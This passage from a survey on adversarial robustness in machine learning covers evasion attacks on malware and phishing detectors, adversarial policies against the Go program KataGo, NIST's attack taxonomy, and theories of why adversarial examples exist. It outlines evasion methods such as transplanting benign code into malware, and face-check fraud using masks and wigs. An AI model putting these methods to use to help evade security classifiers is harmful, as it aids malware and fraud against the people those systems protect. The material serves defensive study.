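Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose on the features. A defender who rules out every such feature-space attack therefore rules out every problem-space attack. The converse also requires that the attacker can realise every allowed change in the features with valid edits. This condition holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but it often fails for programs.

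To show that the real attack is practical, the researchers transplanted slices of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. They only added code, so that the malicious functions would keep working. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps, this could evade DREBIN, a leading malware classifier, and also a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces the attacker to change more features. Producing an evasive app took minutes on average. An earlier attack had added permissions to the list that an app requests, but a defender could undo this by looking for permissions that the app never uses.

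This definition is much more faithful than a limit on the number of changed features, and a computer can check most of it. The test suite is exact once written, although an app may pass every test and still have lost some function that nobody tested. But plausibility usually requires a human judge, as a non-suspicious input does in the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues.

### Every legal move in Go

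Go avoids even that difficulty, because nobody has to judge whether a move looks plausible. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones, and a program can list every legal move and determine the winner. The best programs also play far better than any human, so lack of skill cannot explain their failures.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its weights or gradients. When the adversary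 searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It still won more than half its games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by capturing a large, ring-shaped group of stones, because KataGo misjudges the danger to such "cyclic" groups. Human experts have learned to carry out the attack without a computer, and the adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training.

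The attackers had also found a way to exploit KataGo's decisions to pass. A simple rule could block this by forbidding KataGo to pass while legal moves remain outside its own territory, but nobody found such a patch for the cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Training on known attacks. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games without any search.
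- Repeated adversarial training. The researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary.
- A different network. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

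| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

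In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this adversary took 6 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train its opponent.

The defences did make attacks harder. The December 2023 network lost 65 per cent of its games to the new cyclic attack, but 27 per cent when it searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The separately trained adversary stalled at a 4 per cent win rate when the nine-round program had 4,096 visits. But most of the successful attacks still targeted a cyclic group, as KataGo's developer confirmed for two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. It is easy to teach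 a novice to defend against all of these variants.

An exact attack model therefore does not by itself produce a defence. The attacker's options are precisely defined, but no one can search every strategy. Game theorists have an exact measure of robustness called exploitability, which is how much worse a player does against its worst possible opponent than a perfect player would. Each successful adversary gives only a lower bound on it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. They suggest letting the defended program keep learning while attackers probe it, which would change the order of moves in the standard game.

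Go also lacks an obvious definition of an error. Every game has a loser, so a loss alone does not show that a program is faulty. Tseng and colleagues used three criteria for robustness. A program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation, and extra search during play should let it overcome its weaknesses. The second criterion resembles the limit on computing time in cryptography, but the first again relies on human judgement.

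*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a board-game attack in which errors are clearer. The attacker plays legal moves chosen to make a move-predicting model reply with an illegal one. In one version, the attacker picks the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. An illegal move is always a mistake, and a program that knows the rules can detect it.

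### What attackers do in practice

Few attackers follow fixed rules, so anyone defending a deployed system has to find out what its attackers want and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for this. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

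For systems that classify or predict, the attacker's goal may be to disrupt the service, cause wrong outputs or extract private information. The taxonomy lists six capabilities: control over training data, control over the model, control over test data, control over source code, limited control over training labels, and the ability to submit queries. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full (white-box) to minimal (black-box), with grey-box attacks in between. An adversarial example comes from an attacker who controls test data and wants a wrong output from a deployed model.

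The taxonomy describes the attacker much more fully than a norm and a budget do, but it does not define the perturbation set, because "control over test data" does not specify which changes the attacker may make. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as similar to the original, for instance by some distance measure, and add that altered text must respect meaning and altered network traffic the constraints of the application. The five constraints of Gilmer and colleagues do address which changes the attacker may make.

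The real cases in the NIST report involve no subtle changes to pixels. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them thousands of phishing pages that its detector had been uncertain about. They examined 100 evasive pages closely and found simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

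The company's sample contained pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it may have missed very successful attacks, which would have made the detector confident and wrong. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the lack of concrete evidence in network intrusion, and describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical in that setting.

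Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Attackers may also have to evade more than a machine learning model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to pass them all without getting immediate feedback.

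Many companies do not give outsiders the access that researchers assume. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1 per cent reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack, while 34.6 per cent reported enough for an attack without access to the model. Of the 11 published black-box attacks they compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of respondents set a limit in that range. The mismatch is smaller than this figure suggests, because about 24 per cent of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for all eight attacks.

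Testing with gradients can still be useful to defenders, even if real attackers find their inputs in other ways. If the perturbation set matches the inputs an attacker may submit, a gradient search can reveal a weakness that the attacker might find by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy, trying random changes and keeping the best. The evidence about real attackers is a stronger objection to using a small norm ball than to testing with gradients, because masks, wigs and cropped images lie far outside the ball.

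### One definition per application

Researchers who start from a real attacker can also consider defences that do not require a robust classifier. Gilmer and colleagues mention a voice assistant that alerts its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone that checks the depth of a face as well as its picture. Neither defence would improve the score on a norm-ball benchmark.

The drawback is that every application needs its own definition. Gilmer and colleagues concede that there is no obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves content, and that non-suspicious and content-constrained attacks seem too specific to their settings for a general measure. They suggest studying concrete threats before trying to generalise. For content-preserving changes, they settle for testing models on kinds of change left out of training, without claiming to find the worst case.

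Results under this view are therefore hard to compare. RobustBench can rank image classifiers because they are all tested against the same norm ball, but no common scale relates a spam filter's robustness to that of a Go program. Definitions of an attack can also go out of date. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to withstand deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time. A filter built for that attack offers little protection once spammers put their text in images.

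Pierazzi and colleagues use the same four constraints to describe attacks on face recognition, text, PDFs, JavaScript and programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, but researchers in each field still have to supply their own list of edits and their own tests.

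## The view that adversarial examples are ordinary errors

Every classifier gets some inputs wrong, and an attacker only has to find one. Some researchers therefore think that adversarial examples need no definition of their own. If the error set E contains every input that a classifier gets wrong, an adversarial example is just a member of E that lies close to a given image. The test set attack, which submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, also finds a member of E. If E were empty, no attacker could succeed, whatever the perturbation set, so the remedy is a classifier that generalises better.

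This account has to explain how errors can be so rare among ordinary images and yet so close to almost all of them.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this with geometry. Take an image and a classifier with a flat decision boundary at distance d, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that end up on the wrong side is therefore μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ), which gives

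d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

This is the formula for the certified radius in randomised smoothing, with 1 − μ in place of p.

If σ = 0.1 and the classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of values in the image, n, but the length of the noise does, and is about σ√n. With three values, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. The nearest error is then about 24 times closer than the typical noisy copy, and well inside the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

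Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with standard training, others trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its nearest errors were further from the images than the formula predicts.

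Predicted and measured distances match less closely for single images. An ImageNet network misclassified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08, which implies that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance to the nearest "poodle" error.

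For noisy images, Ford and colleagues replace the measurement with a theorem. If a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and a flat boundary is the best case for the defender. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, but it covers only the noisy copies, not the clean image at their centre. It also assumes that noise never changes the correct label, just as the norm-ball model assumes that every image in the ball keeps its label.

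If adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are the same kind of error, a method that reduces either should reduce the other. Adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy images, and training on noisy images made them somewhat more robust to attack. Several defences that other researchers had already broken did not improve accuracy on noisy images, so a noise test could have exposed them with little effort. But an adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small changes without becoming more accurate on noisy images, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55.3 per cent on images with severely altered contrast, against 85.7 per cent for the standard one.

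Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial errors with ordinary test errors on an artificial visual task where they knew the true decision boundary. They used enough training data to approximate an endless supply. The remaining test errors lay close to the true boundary, on images that people also find harder, whereas adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. This counts against the simplest version of the view, because near-unlimited ordinary data did not remove the adversarial examples. But training with Gaussian noise removed about 90 per cent of the adversarial errors, and those that remained looked much like test errors. That result fits well with Ford and colleagues' formula, which depends on accuracy in noise and not on clean images.

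### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also trace adversarial examples to normal learning, but do not expect better generalisation to remove them. A network trained for accuracy uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns also hold for new images, yet a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them.

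They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ]

is positive too, so that it still tends to agree after the attacker's worst change. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. The perturbation set S is part of the definition, so this theory does not get rid of the attack model. A feature is fragile only relative to the changes that somebody has decided should not matter.

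To separate the two kinds of feature in CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. They made the "robust" one as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, and let g(x) be its activations in the layer just before the output.
2. For each training image x, start from another training image chosen at random.
3. Change that image by gradient descent until its activations are close to g(x), and give the result the label of x.

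The new image shares with x only what the robust network responds to. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. They then trained new networks on each set of images in the standard way and tested them on the original test images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Unmodified | L2 attack, 0.25 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
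|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Standard, on the robust set | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, on the control set | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the robust set produced a partly robust network without using attacks during that training. The result still depended on earlier attacks, because the images were made using an adversarially trained network.

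In the other construction, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to change each training image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance, so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then relabelled the image with that wrong label, so every image in the set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet when the wrong labels were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these images reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set.

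In a harder version, every class received the next class's label, so everything a person can see in the pictures was paired with the wrong label. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent, more than four times the chance level, so it must have learned something from the tiny perturbations that also holds for ordinary images.

### Bugs as well as features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses to these experiments in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attacks also add faint traces of visible features. A linear classifier restricted to provably robust features and trained on the random-label set scored 23.5 per cent on the original test images, so these traces may explain part of the 63.3 per cent. When trained on the shifted-label set, it scored 6.8 per cent, which is below chance, so the traces do not explain the more surprising result from that set.

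Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7 per cent test accuracy. Wallace argued that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, which the new network partly copies. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had meant this kind of copying, since a new network could not become accurate by copying features that don't generalise.

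*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the most damaging response to a sweeping reading of the earlier paper's title. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, kept giving the right answer. These attacks succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time against their target. Against a freshly trained network they succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD. A network trained on the resulting mislabelled images scored 2.5 per cent on the original test set. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing that helps another network classify ordinary images.

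Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. In this task, overfitting causes the adversarial examples, and stopping training early prevents them.

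Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features. They claim that fixing the bugs will not be enough as long as useful, fragile features remain.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind is. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered image also changed the average answer of four others, trained the same way from different random starts. A score of 1 means the average answer changed as much as it would between two real images of the classes involved, and a score near 0 suggests a bug in one network. With an L∞ limit of 3/255 on CIFAR-10, about 40 per cent of successful attacks on a standard network scored below 0.1. At the usual 8/255, only 0.2 per cent did. The measure assumes that whatever transfers between networks is a feature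 of the data, an assumption that Nakkiran's experiments support but do not prove.

In one experiment, regularisation removed many of the bugs but left the fragile features as they were. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly, reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at 3/255 from about 40 to 16 per cent. But the average L2 change needed to alter a feature of the data stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

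A training set does not fully determine which features a network will use. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on a robust training set, it classified 42.2 per cent of images correctly under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where adversarial training scored 61.6 per cent. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 used features, not bugs, so the network seems to have learned fragile features again from images meant to exclude them.

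### How networks store features

Two recent papers look for the cause inside the network. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and every direction has length 1, a later layer that looks for feature j receives

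aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

Interference is the sum of what other features add to the target feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 changes the reading by 0.5, much as many tiny pixel changes add up in a linear model.

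Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. The activations of robust versions were easier to break down into separate features, which is indirect evidence of less superposition.

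Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for a small linear network from the overlapping directions it uses to represent features. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the derived attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had a separate dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The theory also accounts for why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on strongly correlated data arranged their features alike, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5 per cent when the data had no correlations.

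In image classifiers, overlap between the classes predicted the pattern of an attack well when the last layer had only two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

They also report a result that weakens the hope that regularisation will help. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a network used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that interference had more influence on the attacks, but not that the network became easier to fool.

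### Would a model of the data help?

Most classifiers learn only the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, p(x | y), and picks the label that makes the image most probable. An altered image might have a low probability under every class, which would distinguish it from natural images.

The deep-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Ruslan Salakhutdinov supported this idea on a panel at a theory workshop in December 2017. This account relies only on two attendees' paraphrased notes, Vodrahalli's *NIPS 2017 Workshop* (2017) and *NIPS 2017 Deep learning panel* (2017). In both, Bengio suggests that people resist such attacks because they know a lot about how images are distributed, and adds that attempts to combine such knowledge with classifiers had not been convincing. Salakhutdinov agrees that good generative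 models would help but says they are hard to build. Percy Liang, a Stanford machine-learning researcher, replies that an attacker can target the generative model too. The notes differ on one of Bengio's remarks. In Vodrahalli's version, he says small perturbations "should then change the category", while in the other, he says a small perturbation would not disturb a model that captured the scene in three dimensions.

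A theoretical case in the paper by Ilyas and colleagues supports Liang's reply. Each of the two classes is a Gaussian distribution, and a generative classifier models both distributions exactly. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this classifier can still be vulnerable, because its sensitivity to a change depends on how the data vary, while the limit on the attacker's change is measured in ordinary distance.

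For example, suppose each input has two values, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, and the two classes are centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The best possible classifier relies mainly on the second value, which is small but varies very little, and is right 98.7 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts that value by 0.2 reduces its accuracy to 9 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 84.1 per cent of the time, and 78.8 per cent of the time after an attacker shifts that value by 0.2.

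A check for improbable inputs would not help much. Moving the first class's centre by 0.2 takes it to (1, −0.1), and about one in seven genuine members of the other class are at least as atypical as that point. By the true probabilities, the altered point belongs to the other class. Classifying it that way counts as an error only if someone has decided that the second value should not matter, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

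The proposal may work better on real images. When Kindermans and Staats restricted the attacker to realistic images, adversarial errors fell by 90 per cent, so a reliable detector of unrealistic images could have stopped most of the attacks on their task. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that non-robust features are of little use to diffusion models, which learn to generate images, or to other methods that learn without labels. This suggests that non-robust features are partly shortcuts specific to training on labels. But networks that learned without labels from robust features were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack, so changing what a network learns to predict did not make it robust.

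### What the view predicts

If adversarial examples are ordinary errors, robustness should rise with accuracy and the amount of training data, without any need for attacks during training. Ilyas and colleagues predict instead that standard training will keep using fragile features, however much data it has, as long as those features help the network classify ordinary images.

The noise relation implies that the optimistic prediction requires a large improvement in accuracy on noisy images. To push the nearest error beyond an L2 distance of 0.5, a classifier with a flat boundary would have to misclassify fewer than about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9 per cent of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images.

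## Does the norm ball allow the right inputs?

Even people who regard adversarial examples as ordinary errors need someone to decide which changes to an input should not matter. Most published work uses a norm ball to define these changes.

A norm ball is too wide if it contains images whose correct label has changed, and too narrow if it leaves out images that a person would still label the same way. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that Lp norms have both faults, because closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Only the first fault threatens the necessary-condition argument, which requires every image in the ball to keep its label. The second makes passing the test weaker evidence of robustness.

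### How far scaling can go

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether CIFAR-10 networks still fail on so many images because the networks and their training sets are too small.

They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The quality of the images varied too. They measured it by FID, a score that is zero when generated images match real ones statistically. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the scale of its training. For images of perfect quality, it is

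L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Poorer images give a larger E, which more data cannot remove.

According to the law, the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images for its computing budget. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59 per cent under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the previous record. A longer run on 500 million images, counting repeats, reached 73.71 per cent, the top result on RobustBench in April 2026.

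The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90 per cent, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record run. The 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

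The plateau is extrapolated far beyond the data, since none of their image generators had an FID below 1.65 and nobody can observe E directly. Two versions of the law put E at 0.48 and 0.52, but both were fitted to the same set of training runs. All the networks shared one basic design and one training method, so a different method might level off at a different value.

### Asking people

Networks might stop at 90 per cent because the training method is poor, or because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack.

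Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered version of each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions, and their accuracy was about 25 per cent lower on the altered images than on the clean ones. GPT-4 labelled 44.12 per cent of the altered images correctly. If people also labelled correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46 per cent, very close to the predicted plateau.

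Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people who labelled it were correct, or if one was correct with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. On 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The others showed no clear object. Excluding all the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent.

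The study is small, and all three people belonged to the team that ran it. They never saw the other 7,371 altered images. The 90.46 per cent figure is not a measurement of human robustness, because the attack was aimed at a network, and one aimed at people might have fooled them more often. The figures imply that people labelled about 64 per cent of the altered images correctly, and somewhat less than 90 per cent of the clean ones. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise before anyone altered them. That the two estimates agree at 90 per cent is suggestive, but it may be partly luck.

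The number of invalid images could also be an underestimate. AutoAttack searches for images that make the network change its answer, not for images in the ball that people would relabel but the network would not. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes made with robust networks sway people far more than changes made with standard ones, so attacks may produce more invalid images as networks improve.

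Taken at face value, the count means that the correct label changes inside the ball for at least 7 per cent of test images. More than a quarter of the record network's failures are then poor evidence against it. On the other 1,902 images, somebody could still recognise the right answer, but the network got it wrong. The necessary-condition argument therefore still shows that today's networks are not robust, but it cannot justify aiming for 100 per cent, because a network with that score would have to give answers that people reject.

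### Robust and wrong

The standard game never penalises a network for keeping its answer when it should have changed it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for exactly these mistakes. Let f(x) be the network's label for an image and O(x) the label that people give it. They looked for an altered image x* within the budget such that

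f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x)

They used handwritten digits, the only images on which networks could already withstand attacks with large budgets. For each digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted the training images of other digits, picked the one closest to the original, and changed the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

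| L∞ budget | Success rate, automatic | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested the images made with a budget of 0.4 on a network proven to have at least 87 per cent robust accuracy at that budget. On 100 automatically altered images, the network returned the original label 96 times, but its label matched the one people gave only 63 times. On the images altered by hand, its label matched people's 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but the right label had changed on many of these images.

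Networks trained to be robust did worse here than an undefended one. Among the images that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, the undefended network predicted the new label 33 per cent of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Even training with budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to this attack.

These results change the meaning of one of the best-measured figures in the field, the robust accuracy of just over 93 per cent that Croce and Hein found for a digit model at a budget of 0.3. If the digits that Tramèr and colleagues tested are typical, about 21 in every 100 balls at that budget contain an image that people would relabel. A model that keeps the original label throughout 93 of every 100 balls must do so in at least 14 of those 21, so it must disagree with people somewhere in about one ball in seven. A classifier that always agreed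 with people would fail the test on about a fifth of the digits, because for those digits no model can both keep the original label throughout the ball and always be right.

Being this insensitive to changes in the image does not hurt a network's ordinary accuracy because the digits in this dataset are centred and straightened, so crude cues work well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and this cue still works after L∞ changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues call such cues overly robust features, the counterpart of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Rotating and shifting the images during training made networks match human labels more often, but networks trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

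A budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and there is less evidence on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues report that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter could reliably fool people with L∞ changes of 25/255 on CIFAR-10, and that another team could turn one class into another at 32/255. Both changes are at least three times the usual budget and far larger than those that fooled AlexNet in 2013, so they are not evidence that labels change under perturbations as small as the AlexNet ones.

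### Why a better radius does not fix the ball

Shrinking the ball can exclude every relabelled image, but it usually also excludes many images that keep the original label. For an image x, the radius must be smaller than ε*(x), the distance to the nearest image with a different label. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible, so any L2 ball that includes the noisy image also includes the pineapple.

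Some norms separate labels better than others. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview based on a talk by Goodfellow, includes a handwritten 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, so an L2 ball large enough to include that noise would also include the other digit. In the L∞ norm, the two digits are 0.996 apart, because at least one pixel differs by almost the full range. This is a good reason to prefer L∞ when assuming that nearby images share a label, although the human study shows that labels can change well before one digit fully turns into another.

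A perfect distance would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task:

1. Take one correctly labelled image from each class.
2. Measure the distance from a new image to each of them.
3. The labelled image from the right class must be the nearest, so give the new image its label.

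This works for any new image, so anyone with a perfect distance already has a perfect classifier. The proof covers the Lp norms, LPIPS and every other perceptual distance. It doesn't rule out using the ball in the necessary-condition argument, which needs only a radius small enough to keep labels fixed.

### What the ball leaves out

A person would hardly notice if a sharp edge between black and white in a picture moved by one pixel, but some values would change by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the usual L∞ budget. For a vertical edge running the height of a CIFAR-10 image, 96 values would change by 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, which gives an L2 distance of about 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual L2 budget.

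Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ ball. They used larger changes that preserved the content, meaning that people could still read the number.

The first attack changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7, and reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still answered correctly. It took a median of six attempts to cause an error and required no knowledge of the network or its training data.

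A larger ball would not have helped. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the background attack moves an image so far, in every Lp norm, that a ball large enough to include the altered image would also contain images of other digits. The result is consistent with the necessary-condition argument, but it shows that passing the norm-ball test can provide little protection.

Certificates have the same gap. In *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) limited changes to an image by their nuclear norm, the sum of a change's singular values when it is written as a matrix. This favours changes with a simple structure across rows and columns, which tend to look like blur that a viewer might take for an ordinary flaw. Certificates for Lp balls may offer little protection against such changes.

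### Training on one set and testing on another

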